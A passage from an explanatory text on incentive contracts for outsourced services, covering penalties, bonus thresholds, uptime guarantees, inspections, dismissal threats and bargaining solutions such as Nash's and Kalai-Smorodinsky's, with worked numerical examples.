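The client must not set the bar any lower than that, because with a bar of 4.5, for example, the provider could cut its effort to 4.5 and still be sure of its pay. A proof in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (2025) uses the same reasoning to rule out bonus targets below the worst result that the intended effort can produce.

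When luck is normally distributed, output has no lower limit, but an extremely bad result is close to proof that the provider shirked. With $h = 4$, a provider that shirks is about 400 times as likely as one that works to produce an output of −4, and about 22,000 times as likely to produce −8. Mirrlees's client therefore pays a fixed fee and punishes only results this extreme. The table shows how severe the penalty has to be if effort still costs 20. It measures the penalty by how much it hurts the provider, in the same units as the cost of effort, and treats each period as a month.

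| Output that triggers the penalty | Penalty needed | How often a provider that works suffers it | Average loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 127 | Once in 62 years | 0.17 |
| Below −4 | 880 | Once in 2,600 years | 0.03 |
| Below −6 | 14,800 | Once in 290,000 years | 0.004 |

The client has to compensate the provider only for the average loss, which shrinks towards zero as the penalty grows. The client's total cost therefore approaches the first best, which is the cost of the effort alone. Mirrlees proved that the client can get as close to the first best as it likes but can't reach it exactly.

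Limited liability prevents this. The argument works only if the client can always hurt the provider more, but the provider can lose only what it owns. If bankruptcy is the worst possible outcome for the provider and hurts it as much as a penalty of 127, the client can't go beyond the first row. If the contract allows only a refund of the bill, the client may not reach even the first row.

Risk is the other obstacle. The penalty costs the client little only because a provider that works almost never incurs it, which is true only if performance follows a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal. Long outages are more common than that distribution implies. A severed cable can take a well-run site offline for a day, so even a terrible month may be weak evidence of low effort. A careful provider would then face a real chance of ruin and would charge for that risk.

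*Optimal Project Management* (2026) puts a price on that charge. It studies a risk-averse manager who can secretly make a project's breakdown more likely. The client deters this with a penalty for a breakdown and pays the manager extra while nothing breaks. On average, the extra pay exceeds the penalties. If the extra pay comes to $\psi$ for each expected breakdown, the excess is

$$\psi - \frac{1}{a}\ln(1 + a\psi),$$

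where $a$ reflects the manager's dislike of risk. With $a = 0.01$, a penalty that requires extra pay of 50 costs the client a premium of about 9, and one that requires extra pay of 90 costs it about 26. The best contract therefore makes the penalty as small as it can be while still deterring the manager, the opposite of Mirrlees's advice.

### A contract with two thresholds

Many agreements combine a penalty with a bonus. The provider loses money if its performance falls below the *penalty threshold* and earns extra if it rises above the *bonus threshold*, also called the incentive threshold. Between the two, the provider receives a fixed fee.

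Suppose the client scores the provider's service each month, charges it 30 for a score below 90, and pays it 30 for a score above 96. Some sites would score higher than others without any special effort because they have newer equipment. The provider can raise a site's expected score by $e$ points at a cost of $2e^2$, and luck moves the score up or down with a standard deviation of 1. If each point is worth 8 to the client, the first best is 2 points of effort at every site, because a further point would cost more than 8.

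Let $m$ be the score the provider expects after its effort. A little more effort earns it

$$30\,\varphi(m - 90) + 30\,\varphi(m - 96)$$

per point, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The reward is about 12 per point at either threshold but only 0.3 halfway between them. The provider compares it with the rising cost of effort, and its best choice depends on where it starts.

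| Score without effort | Position | Best effort | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | Far below both thresholds | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| 87 | Below both, penalty threshold just out of reach | 0.0 | 87.0 |
| 88 | Below both, penalty threshold within reach | 2.6 | 90.6 |
| 90 | At the penalty threshold | 1.3 | 91.3 |
| 93 | Between the thresholds | 0.1 | 93.1 |
| 94 | Bonus threshold within reach | 2.6 | 96.6 |
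| 96 | At the bonus threshold | 1.3 | 97.3 |
| 99 | Above both thresholds | 0.0 | 99.0 |

At the worst site, the provider gives up because it would have to spend 72 to raise the expected score to 90 and would still incur the penalty half the time. The change from giving up to trying is abrupt. A provider that starts at 87.2 makes almost no effort, while one that starts at 87.3 makes 2.9 points of effort, more than the client's interest justifies.

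Once the provider is fairly safe from the penalty, it reduces its effort. At a score of 93, it has little risk of a penalty and is too far from the bonus, so it does almost nothing. Its effort returns at about 93.3, when the bonus comes within reach, and fades again above 96. A provider at 99 has already secured the bonus, so any money it spends on improving is wasted. In practice, this pattern would produce scores that bunch just above a target.

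How much the incentive weakens between the two thresholds depends on how far apart they are relative to the random variation in the score. If the client lowered the bonus threshold to 92, the two peaks in the incentive would merge, and an extra point would earn the provider 14.5 halfway between the thresholds and 13.6 at either one. More thresholds with smaller jumps in payment would spread the incentive further, until the contract was almost linear.

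The client could instead set a different threshold for each site, but it would then need to know the starting points, and the provider would have a reason to understate them. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes the same problem inside companies, where managers whose bonus depends on a budget target argue for a low target. Jensen proposes removing every jump and kink from the pay scale, so that each extra unit of performance earns the same amount. If such a scale paid the provider 8 a point, the provider would put in 2 points of effort at each of the eight sites in the table.

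Linear pay, however, exposes the provider to luck at every score, and when the client's payment is capped, the same money would motivate the provider more as a single prize. A threshold is therefore a good choice if the client knows roughly what the provider will score. If the client sets one target for many sites, or knows little about the site, the case for linear pay is stronger.

### When the provider can watch the score

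The analysis so far assumes that the provider chooses its effort once, at the start, but a provider with a monthly target can see how the month is going and adjust. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for passing a monthly sales target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who has already passed the target, or has no hope of passing it, gains by delaying sales until the next month.

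An uptime target has the same weakness. If a site with a monthly target of 99.9% goes down for an hour on the third of the month, the provider has missed the target, and further outages that month carry no extra penalty. A second threshold at a lower uptime would give the provider another penalty to avoid, as the tiers of credits in cloud contracts do.

Effort can also suffer before the result is settled. In a four-week version of the running example, the month is good only if every week passes without an outage. Each week does so with a probability of 0.974 under high effort and 0.841 under low effort, which gives the same 0.9 and 0.5 for the whole month. High effort costs an extra 5 a week. If the first three weeks pass without an outage, high effort in the fourth raises the expected bonus by 0.133 × 50, or about 6.7, so it is worthwhile. In the first week, high effort gains the provider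 only 4.2, less than it costs, because three more weeks of risk and effort lie ahead and reaching the second week is therefore worth 31.6 rather than 50.

The provider therefore does better to make little effort in the first week and switch to high effort only if that week passes without an outage. A bonus of 50 was enough to get high effort from a provider that had to choose one level for the whole month. To get high effort in every week until the first outage, the client would have to raise the bonus to about 56.5.

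Managers can also respond to a bonus target by moving results between periods. Jensen describes executives at a durable-goods manufacturer who were short of their target for the year. In September, they announced that prices would rise by 10% on 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order early. By November, they could see that they would miss the target anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Jensen thinks such managers move future costs into a year when they will miss the target anyway, to make the next target easier. A server contractor that has missed this month's uptime target has a similar reason to bring forward a risky upgrade. Jensen believes that ending these games could sometimes raise productivity by 50% to 100%, but admits that evidence on their cost is limited.

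Cetemen and colleagues first avoid the problem by assuming that nobody, including the provider, sees any output before the end. They then add one review by the client partway through. If the limit on pay is tight, the best contract sorts review scores into up to four groups. After a very bad score, the client ends the contract and pays nothing. After a middling score, the provider continues and must meet a high threshold at the end. After a better score, the final threshold is lower. An exceptional score can earn the provider the full prize immediately, with no further work.

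The review helps because a provider that still has work ahead expects some rent from it. The client can make that rent depend on the early score, so the same money rewards effort twice. A very early review does harm because the score is mostly luck, and a very late one leaves little future work to offer as a reward. If the client can pay a large enough prize, it gains nothing from a review.

### Bonuses for uptime above a target

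Maintenance researchers have studied a softer threshold, at which the payment starts to climb rather than jumping. In *Coordination in maintenance outsourcing*, Tarakci considers a manufacturer whose process fails more often the longer it runs without maintenance. A contractor does preventive maintenance at regular intervals and repairs the process when it breaks down. Tarakci compares three incentive contracts and finds that combining a target uptime with a bonus always leads the contractor to choose the policy that maximises joint profit, and that the parties can divide the gain flexibly.

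To see how the two parts of the contract can do this, suppose an hour of uptime is worth 100 to the manufacturer and a month has 720 hours.

| Maintenance | Hours of uptime | Contractor's cost | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 700 | 3,000 | 67,000 |
| Every week | 710 | 3,600 | 67,400 |
| Twice a week | 712 | 4,400 | 66,800 |

Under a fixed fee, the contractor maintains the process every two weeks, because that is cheapest. If the manufacturer adds a bonus of 100 for every hour above a target of 702, weekly maintenance earns a bonus of 800 and costs an extra 600, so the contractor gains 200 by switching. Twice-weekly maintenance would earn 1,000 but cost an extra 1,400. With weekly maintenance, the manufacturer gets ten more hours, worth 1,000, and pays 800 for them, so it also gains 200.

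With this bonus rate, the contractor counts each hour of uptime at its full value, and the target determines how the contractor and the manufacturer split the gain of 400. At a target of 700, the contractor gets all of it, and at 704 the manufacturer does. Above 704, the contractor goes back to maintaining the process every two weeks, because the bonus no longer covers the cost of the extra maintenance. A higher target can therefore give the client less uptime.

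Tarakci extends the contract to a production line with several stages, each maintained by a different contractor. The stage with the lowest uptime determines the revenue, so the manufacturer may need to offer the bonus to only some of the contractors. Extra uptime at the other stages would not increase revenue.

Joint-profit maximisation is not guaranteed when the contractor dislikes risk. In *Designs of maintenance outsourcing contracts*, Tseng considers a contractor who worries about unpredictable repair costs and receives a fixed payment plus a bonus based on uptime above the target. In some cases, no contract of this form produces the best joint policy, but in others the contractor's dislike of risk makes that policy easier to achieve. One plausible reason is that preventive maintenance protects the contractor from large repair bills, so a contractor who dislikes risk already wants to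 do more of it.

### Uptime guarantees

The penalty version is an uptime guarantee. Hezarkhani, Nagarajan and Tong (2022), in *Toward servitization*, describe it with three numbers: the guaranteed uptime $u$, the price $p$ and the compensation rate $v$. If actual uptime is $x$, as a fraction of the period, the client pays

$$p - v\max(0,\, u - x).$$

Higher effort costs the provider more but reduces the average shortfall below $u$. The provider will choose it over lower effort only if $v$ is at least the extra cost divided by the reduction in the average shortfall.

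When both sides are risk neutral and fully informed, the best contract of this form always has the provider guarantee 100% uptime and compensate the client for all the revenue it loses during downtime. This leads the provider to choose the first-best effort, as selling it the result would. Both sides expect some downtime despite the guarantee, and the price allows for it.

Suppose a machine earns the client 100 if it runs for the whole period. It runs 50% of the time without maintenance, 80% with low effort and 90% with high effort. Low effort costs the provider 10 and high effort costs 18, so the contract can create a gain of 20 with low effort or 22 with high effort. To get high effort, $v$ must be at least 8 / 0.1 = 80. Hezarkhani and colleagues' contract sets $v$ at 100 and the price at 50, which is the revenue the client would lose without maintenance. With high effort, the provider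 expects a penalty of 10 and earns 50 − 10 − 18 = 22. With low effort, it earns 20. The provider makes the offer in this model, so it takes the entire gain. If the client could bargain the price down to 39, each side would gain 11 and the provider would still choose high effort.

If the client pays by the hour of uptime, as Rolls-Royce has sold jet-engine maintenance since 1962, a single rate has to both split the money between client and provider and motivate the provider. The client in the example would pay at most 40 for high effort, or 44.4 for a full period of uptime. At that rate, the provider earns 22 with high effort and 25.6 with low effort, so it chooses low effort. A client that foresees this will pay at most 37.5 for a full period, and the total gain drops to 20.

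An uptime guarantee below 100% can also distort the provider's effort, because some downtime doesn't breach it. The provider then cares about preventing the outages that do, rather than all outages. Guarantees range from 98% for some scanners and wind turbines to 100% for some trucks and cloud services.

The model's compensation rate is much rarer in contracts than its 100% guarantee. One cloud company that Hezarkhani and colleagues cite, US Cloud, promised 100% uptime and took 20% off the monthly subscription for every three hours of downtime. That is generous for a service credit, but 15 hours of downtime would use up the whole bill. Unless the company also paid cash, further downtime would cost it nothing, however much it cost the client. The model also assumes that the provider knows what downtime costs the client. If it doesn't, the client has a reason to understate its revenue so the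 provider will charge less.

### Mild penalties when no court can enforce them

Uptime is easy to record, so a court can usually tell whether a provider owes compensation. Podaneva (2024), in *Healthcare Provider Efforts vs Fees*, considers results that both sides can see but neither can prove in court. One example is a hospital that hires a firm to maintain its medical equipment. The hospital promises a bonus for good results and the firm agrees to a deduction for poor ones, but they keep these promises only because they want to continue working together. If either breaks its promise, the relationship ends permanently.

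This limits how far apart the payments for good and bad results can be. If the gap is too wide, the hospital will refuse to pay the bonus after a good month, or the firm will refuse the deduction after a bad one. In Podaneva's model, which builds on earlier work by Jonathan Levin, the gap can be at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1 - \delta}(s - \bar{s}).$$

Here $s$ is the joint payoff per period from continuing, $\bar{s}$ is the two sides' total payoff if they parted, and $\delta$ is the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. Within that limit, the best contract has one step. The hospital pays the higher amount if the result passes a threshold and the lower amount otherwise.

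So a mild penalty may be the largest one the relationship can support. In the running example, high effort requires a gap of 50, and the parties gain 60 a month from staying together. They can sustain the gap without a court if $\delta$ is at least 0.45. If each could easily replace the other and they gained only 5 a month from staying together, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.91. A client that can switch providers easily may therefore find it harder to make an informal bonus credible.

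In Podaneva's numerical example, the hospital pays only about 5% less when results fall below the threshold. The example assumes that the firm's effort affects the result ten times as strongly as the hospital's and that $\delta$ is 0.9. If results are not very sensitive to effort, the hospital pays 13.56 above the threshold and 12.83 below it. If results are six times as sensitive, it pays 13.72 and 12.98. The gap barely changes, but the hospital puts much more of its own effort into making the arrangement work, for example through training and regular feedback. Podaneva concludes that the penalty and the hospital's effort should rise together as results become more sensitive to effort, which they might be for surgical equipment compared with cleaning.

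The formula for the gap is more persuasive than these figures. Output in the example never exceeds 1, so payments of about 13 make sense only if the hospital would suffer a large loss without the firm. The simulations also give inconsistent results for how patient the parties must be. In one, the relationship can be sustained at a $\delta$ of 0.9 for sensitivities up to 60, but in another the minimum is 0.95 for a sensitivity of 50. Podaneva acknowledges that ending the relationship after a single breach is a strong assumption, since in practice the two sides might renegotiate.

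## The client's own choices: effort, inspection and ending the contract

The hospital in Podaneva's model trains its staff and gives the maintenance firm feedback, because keeping equipment in order takes work from both sides. Many other outsourced services also depend on the client's effort. A retailer has to warn its server contractor about a coming sale, and a law firm has to send documents that an AI model can read. The contract affects the client's effort as well as the provider's, and it can give the client reasons to behave badly.

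### Two efforts and one result

Suppose the provider puts in effort $a$ at a cost of $a^2/2$, the client puts in effort $b$ at a cost of $b^2/2$, and the output is $a + b$. The provider receives a share $s$ of the output and the client keeps the rest. Another unit of effort earns the provider $s$ and costs it $a$, so the provider stops at $a = s$. By the same reasoning, the client stops at $b = 1 - s$.

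| Provider's share | Provider's effort | Client's effort | Output | Total cost of effort | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First best | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An equal split is best and achieves three quarters of the first-best surplus. Output is the same at every split because one side cuts its effort by as much as the other raises it.

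Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no way of dividing the output solves this problem. Nobody can tell who eased off, so the contract can get full effort from both the provider and the client only if each loses a full unit when output falls by one unit. Those losses add up to two units, but the two sides together have only one unit less to share. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof that also covers contracts with jumps in payment.

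The two sides could get around this by agreeing to give money away if output falls short. In the example, each could receive 1 if output reached 2, and a third party would take everything otherwise. Full effort would then earn each side 0.5, and either side would earn less by easing off. But the third party would profit from a shortfall, so it could pay the provider 0.6 to do nothing and collect the client's contribution of 1. Both sides would also want to cancel the agreement after a shortfall. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that the method does not generally achieve the first best if the parties dislike risk.

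Ordinary service contracts keep the money between the two parties, so a penalty on the provider is income for the client.

### Repairing a system together

*Contract Design for Collaborative Response to Service Disruptions* (Jansen, 2016) models a client and a provider that both have to respond when an IT system fails. One motivating case is the Indian telecoms company Bharti Airtel, which outsourced its IT to IBM but kept control of the telecom network, which was tightly connected to the IT. IBM's engineers could do little in an outage unless Bharti gave them access, information and staff.

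Before any failure, the client buys response capacity $x$ and the provider buys $y$. If failures occur at rate $\lambda$, average downtime is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\bar\mu\, x^{\alpha} y^{\beta}},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is a scale factor and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much each side's capacity matters. Because the two capacities multiply, more help from the client makes each unit of the provider's capacity more effective. It also tempts the provider to free-ride, because shorter outages mean smaller penalties. With $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, a client that doubled its capacity would lead the provider to cut its own by about a fifth.

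Suppose a full month of downtime would cost the client 1,000, the system fails once every five months on average, and capacity costs 1 per unit. The provider pays a penalty proportional to downtime. The table shows how both sides respond with $\bar\mu$ set to 1.

| Penalty as a share of the client's loss | Client's capacity | Provider's capacity | Average downtime | Cost of downtime and capacity |
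|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 2.8% | 42.4 |
| 75% | 3.8 | 11.4 | 3.0% | 45.6 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 16.4 | 3.7% | 54.8 |
| First best | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.0% | 40.0 |

The best penalty is half the client's loss. Each side then invests $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the first-best amount, or about 71%. A harsher penalty makes the provider supply more capacity but increases downtime, because the client has less to lose and puts in less effort. With a moderate penalty, the total cost in this example is only 6% above the first best.

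If the client can write its own capacity into the contract, the two parties can again reach the first best. The client promises 10 units of capacity and charges the provider for the client's whole loss, and a fixed fee compensates the provider for the penalties it expects to pay. Jansen gives Gothaer Systems as an example of a client whose contribution is easier to see. It replaced its insurance group's old collection systems with a standard product from the software company SAP.

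This is most valuable to a risk-averse client, because the client can then pass all the risk to a risk-neutral provider. It is less valuable if the provider is also risk-averse, since the provider would demand a high fee for bearing the risk. In the model, when the client's contribution is hard to see, greater risk aversion on either side raises average uptime but lowers the client's expected payoff. Higher uptime can therefore be a sign that one side is spending too much on the system.

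### Choosing a contract for joint work

*Contracting for Collaborative Services* (Roels, Karmarkar and Carr, 2008) compares three kinds of contract for work such as consulting and IT outsourcing. Under a fixed-fee contract, the provider promises either a certain amount of work or a certain result. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays by the hour and decides how many hours to buy. Under a performance-based contract, the provider gets a share of the outcome.

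The later, published version of *Contracting for Collaborative Services* finds that the best contract depends on whose effort matters more. A fixed fee for achieving a set result works best when the provider's effort matters more, a time-and-materials contract when the client's does, and a performance-based contract when both matter equally. This makes sense because the side with more influence over the result should have more to gain from it, and when both sides have equal influence, both need a stake.

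In the 2008 version, each contract has a weakness. A fixed fee adapts badly to surprises, because the parties settle one side's effort before they know how hard the job will be. Time and materials adapts well, but the hours must be checked. The performance-based contract needs no checking but weakens both sides' incentives, as in the example of $a + b$. If output is proportional to $x^{1/4}y^{1/4}$, the 2008 formulas give the provider half the outcome and achieve 75% of the first-best payoff. Time and materials would do better unless checking added more than about 78% to the cost of the provider's work. A client that can verify hours cheaply may prefer to pay by the hour even when both sides' efforts matter equally.

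Roels and colleagues observe a similar choice at HCL America, a software developer. HCL charged for time and materials when nobody could specify a project in advance, and on those projects the client supervised HCL's engineers daily. It charged a fixed price when the client could define exactly what the program should do.

If several clients share one provider, they can also free-ride on each other. Each client's help improves the service for all of them, but that client alone bears the burden of helping.

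### Inspecting the work

Sometimes the client can pay to see the provider's effort instead of inferring it from results. In the running example, low effort saves the provider 20 a month. Suppose an inspection always reveals the effort level, and the provider has posted a bond, from which it forfeits 80 if an inspection finds low effort. If the client inspects with probability $q$, low effort is unprofitable when

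$$80q \ge 20,$$

so inspecting a quarter of the time is enough. The client can then pay a flat 30, which covers the cost of high effort. If each inspection costs 8, inspections cost 2 a month on average, and the client keeps $90 - 30 - 2 = 58$. With the bonus of 50, it kept only 45.

Without the bond, the client could only withhold the fee of 30, so it would have to inspect two months out of every three and would keep about 54.7.

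It is hard for the client to keep paying for inspections that it expects to find nothing. Suppose it cannot commit to a schedule, and its only gain from an inspection is the 80 it collects if it finds low effort. If the provider always worked hard, the client would stop inspecting to save the 8, and the provider would then stop working hard. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when the client inspects a quarter of the time and the provider chooses low effort a tenth of the time. At that rate of low effort, the client expects to collect $0.1 \times 80 = 8$ per inspection, which just covers the cost. The client's average payoff drops from 58 to 56.

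In this pattern, how often the provider shirks depends on the client's costs and gains. If low effort saved the provider 40 instead of 20, the client would inspect twice as often, but the provider would still shirk a tenth of the time. To reduce shirking, the parties could make inspections cheaper or the penalty larger. They could also solve the commitment problem directly, for example by paying an outside auditor in advance for a set number of unannounced visits.

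Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Clause for Concern*, study a client that pays for a second opinion on the result. A buyer of AI-written code, for example, can check at almost no cost whether the code compiles, then decide whether to pay an expert to review it. The review may use up the whole gain from the deal. If good work is worth 2 and costs 1 to produce, and the client needs a review costing 1 to tell it from bad work, the client gains nothing.

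They also find that if the client can commit to inspecting at random, there may be no best contract. In the running example, the client can always save money by inspecting less often and paying more for a pass. If it inspected once in a hundred months and paid 3,000 for a pass, the provider would expect 30 a month and would work hard, and inspections would cost the client an average of 0.08 a month. Inspecting once in a thousand months and paying 30,000 would cost even less. But a client that had promised 3,000 for a pass would lose 3,008 each time it inspected, so the provider would have good reason to doubt that it ever would. Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract exists again if the client cannot commit to how often it will inspect, or if it is not allowed to pay more after an inspection than without one.

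The provider may also be able to influence how often the client inspects. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a provider that can skip a costly safety step but loses its pay if an inspection reveals this or an accident follows. Suppose the step costs 6 and skipping it carries a 5% chance of an accident. If the provider expects to earn 30, the client must inspect about 16% of the time to deter skipping. If it expects to earn 60, about 5% is enough, because it has more to lose. When inspections become more expensive, the client therefore inspects less and pays more. A provider can gain by making inspections more expensive, for example by keeping poor records or making its site hard to visit. A client that foresees this can require logs and access in the contract.

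### Ending the contract

A client that cannot collect money from its provider can still take away the provider's future earnings, which a buyer of AI services can often do by cancelling. In *Optimal Contract for Machine Repair and Maintenance*, Tian, Sun and Duenyas work out how best to use this threat with a contractor who repairs a machine when it is down and maintains it when it is running. The client sees only whether the machine is running and reimburses the contractor's effort costs as they arise, so a contractor who shirks keeps the money.

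In one of their examples, maintenance costs 0.8 per unit of time and reduces the failure rate from 9 to 6. To make maintenance worthwhile, each breakdown must cost the contractor at least $0.8/(9 - 6)$, or about 0.27. Repair work costs 1 per unit of time and raises the repair rate from 2 to 5, so each repair must earn the contractor at least $1/(5 - 2)$, or about 0.33.

The client records these amounts in a running balance of the future earnings it has promised the contractor, rather than paying or collecting them straight away. Tian and colleagues compare this balance to a meter. A repair raises it by 0.33 and a breakdown lowers it by 0.27. It also climbs steadily while the machine runs and falls while the machine is down. If the balance reaches zero, the client ends the contract. Once it reaches an upper limit, the client starts paying the contractor in cash, and from then on the contractor's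 job is safe.

The table shows what each side can expect if the machine is down at the start.

| Arrangement | Client | Contractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contractor | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |
| A contractor the client can never dismiss | 0.63 | 1.85 | 2.48 |
| A contractor the client can dismiss | 1.75 | 0.47 | 2.21 |

The contractor creates the most value when its job is secure, but it keeps so much of that value that the client would do better not hiring it. The threat of dismissal reduces the total value by about 0.27 but makes hiring worthwhile for the client.

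With the starting balance that is best for the client, even a contractor who works hard has about a one in five chance of losing the contract during the first outage, and one who shirks has about a one in two chance.

Dismissal matters less if good work is more valuable. In another example, the machine earns more and breaks down less often, and the client expects 5.41 with the threat of dismissal, 4.82 without it and 2.55 with no contractor. In this example, a breakdown must cost the contractor more than a repair earns it, so the balance may be too low after a repair to cover the next breakdown. When that happens, the best contract has the client draw lots to decide whether to end the contract or raise the balance to the minimum, though a firm seems unlikely to dismiss a contractor by lottery just after a successful repair.

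All of these results require the client to keep its word in two situations where it would gain by breaking it. When the balance reaches zero, dismissing the contractor leaves the client with 1.40, but forgiving the contractor and starting again would be worth 1.75. A contractor that expects forgiveness has less reason to work. When the balance is at its limit and the machine breaks down, keeping the contractor is worth only 0.63 to the client, so the client would gain by dismissing the contractor with the best record. The contract can prevent such a dismissal by allowing dismissal only for stated failures, or by making a client that leaves for any other reason pay out the balance.

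### When the client profits from failure

A penalty paid to the client reduces its loss from failure, and a large enough penalty makes failure profitable. In the running example, a good month is worth 100 to the client. If the penalty for a bad month is 50, the client is still 50 better off in a good month than in a bad one. If the penalty is 120, the client is 20 better off in a bad month and has no reason to help the contractor. Even exact compensation, as in the uptime guarantee of Hezarkhani and colleagues, leaves the client indifferent between uptime and downtime, which is harmless only if the service requires nothing from the client.

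The simplest safeguard is to keep the penalty below the client's loss, as the best contract in Jansen's model does when nobody can verify the client's contribution. Clients may need persuading to accept a lower penalty, since participants who played the client in Jansen's experiment tended to set penalties too high.

A client that can change the target after signing may also raise it to avoid paying. In the earlier example of a prize for clearing a bar, a prize of 29.3 was just enough to get the provider to work when the bar was 2. If the client raised the bar to 4 and the provider kept working, the client would save about 10 per period. But the provider would stop, because working costs it 20 and would now increase its expected prize by only 14. To prevent this, the parties can fix the target and the method of measurement before the work starts, along with a rule for changing them.

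Withheld cooperation is harder to deal with, because the client may just be slow. The contract can list what the client must supply and by when, and excuse the provider from penalties for delays the client causes. Roels and colleagues recommend that a provider working for a fixed fee agree in advance on what happens if the client does not do its part. Such clauses need good records of who was waiting for whom. Otherwise, a provider can blame its own delays on the client, and the two may end up in court over the client's duties.

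The parties could also pay the penalty to a third party, so that the client never profits from failure. This would work well if an auditor inspects on a fixed schedule, but if the client decides when to inspect, this arrangement would remove its reason to do so. In the inspection example, a client that received only half of the 80 would find inspections worthwhile only if the provider shirked a fifth of the time, twice as often as before.

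## When both sides reach similar fractions of their best payoff

In the running example, a bonus of 50 gets high effort whatever the fixed fee, so the two sides can divide the total of 60 in many ways without changing the work. Bargaining theory, the study of how parties divide the gains from an agreement, has several rules for choosing a division. One compares each side's payoff with the most it could have got.

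### The most each side could get

A party's *maximum reachable payoff* is the most it could expect from any contract that the other party would accept and the provider would carry out. With limited liability, the client's maximum is 45, which it keeps when it pays the bonus but no fee. The provider's maximum is 60, which it would get from a fee of 45 plus the bonus. Together, these payments cost the client 90 on average, which equals the value of high effort to the client.

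A party's *payoff fraction* is its expected gain from the contract divided by its maximum gain. If party $i$ expects $u_i$ from the contract, could get at most $m_i$ and would get $d_i$ without a contract, the fraction is

$$\frac{u_i - d_i}{m_i - d_i}.$$

In the example, $d_i$ is zero for both sides, so a client that receives 30 has a payoff fraction of 30/45, or 67%.

The two sides can't both reach 100%, because their maxima add up to 105 and the total is only 60. They can always both reach at least half, because each would average at least 50% if a coin toss decided which side got its maximum. Here the client would average 22.5 and the provider 37.5. The provider's average is more than half its maximum of 60 because even the client's best contract leaves the provider a rent of 15.

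### The equal-fraction solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed the best outcome that gives both sides the same fraction. If the provider gets $U$ and the client gets the rest, this requires

$$\frac{U}{60} = \frac{60 - U}{45}.$$

The contract sets a fixed fee of 19.3 and a bonus of 50. The provider gets 34.3 and the client gets 25.7, each 4/7 (about 57%) of its maximum payoff.

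Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that only this solution meets four requirements, or axioms. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them formally. In plain terms, they are:

- *Efficiency*: no other reachable outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- *Symmetry*: if the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same payoff.
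- *Scale invariance*: the units don't matter, so counting the client's payoff in euros instead of dollars leads to the same contract.
- *Monotonicity*: if new options appear and the other side's maximum stays the same, a party never ends up with less.

To prove this, we measure each side's payoff as a fraction of its maximum. We first assume that the parties have only four options: no deal, everything for the client, everything for the provider, or 4/7 for each. They can also draw lots among these. The choice looks the same from both sides, so by symmetry and efficiency each side gets 4/7. We then add all the other contracts. Neither maximum changes, so by monotonicity neither side can get less than 4/7. No contract gives one side more than 4/7 without giving the other less than 4/7, so each side still gets 4/7.

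With more than two parties, the method naturally extends to making the smallest fraction as large as possible. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) notes that this can produce several solutions, some of them inefficient. A client with many contractors would therefore need another rule to choose among the solutions.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash had proposed in 1950 to maximise the product of the two gains instead. In the example, $U(60 - U)$ is largest when each side gains 30, so the client pays a fee of 15 plus the bonus. The provider then gets 50% of its maximum and the client gets 67%.

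Nash's solution meets the first three requirements but replaces monotonicity with *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means the outcome stays the same if the parties lose options they would not have chosen anyway.

The two solutions differ here because of limited liability. Without it, each side could get up to 60, and both solutions give each side 30, half of its maximum. Limited liability rules out contracts that pay the client more than 45. A split of 30 each is still possible, so Nash's solution doesn't change. The equal-fraction solution shifts 4.3 from the client to the provider because the client's maximum is now lower. This is hard to defend as fair in every case. The provider gets a larger share because it cannot pay penalties, so it might gain by signing contracts through a subsidiary that owns nothing.

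Nash's solution also has an oddity, which is that it can leave one side worse off when the available contracts improve. Suppose each side could get at most 100 and the best compromise gives each 75. A better monitoring tool then makes possible a contract that gives the provider 100 and the client 70, along with lotteries between that contract and the client's maximum. For any payoff the provider demands, the client can now get at least as much as before. Yet Nash's solution switches to the new contract, and the client's payoff falls from 75 to 70. The equal-fraction solution raises each side's payoff to about 77.

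*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) shows that the two solutions can be at most about 0.37 apart when each side's payoff is measured as a fraction of its maximum. This happens when Nash's solution gives one side its maximum and the other side half of its maximum, while the equal-fraction solution gives each side two thirds. In the running example, the distance is about 0.12.

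| Contract | Provider's effort | Provider expects | Client expects | Provider's fraction | Client's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, bonus of 50 (client's best) | High | 15 | 45 | 25% | 100% |
| Fee of 15, bonus of 50 (Nash) | High | 30 | 30 | 50% | 67% |
| Fee of 19.3, bonus of 50 (equal fractions) | High | 34.3 | 25.7 | 57% | 57% |
| Fee of 45, bonus of 50 (provider's best) | High | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
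| Flat fee of 32.9 | Low | 22.9 | 17.1 | 38% | 38% |

### Equal fractions of a smaller total

In the last row of the table, a flat fee of 32.9 gives both sides the same fraction of their best payoff, but the provider puts in low effort and the total is only 40. Both sides would be better off at 4/7, so equal fractions alone do not show that a contract is good. The contract reaches the better outcome only if four conditions hold.

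To satisfy the incentive constraint, the payment for a good month must exceed the payment for a bad month by at least 50, however the parties share the gain. If they cut this bonus below 50 to reach equal fractions of their best payoffs, they would have a gain of 40 to divide instead of 60.

The contract also needs a term, here the fixed fee, that shifts payoff between the client and the provider without changing effort. The target in Tarakci's uptime contracts can also do this within limits, but a single rate per hour of uptime cannot.

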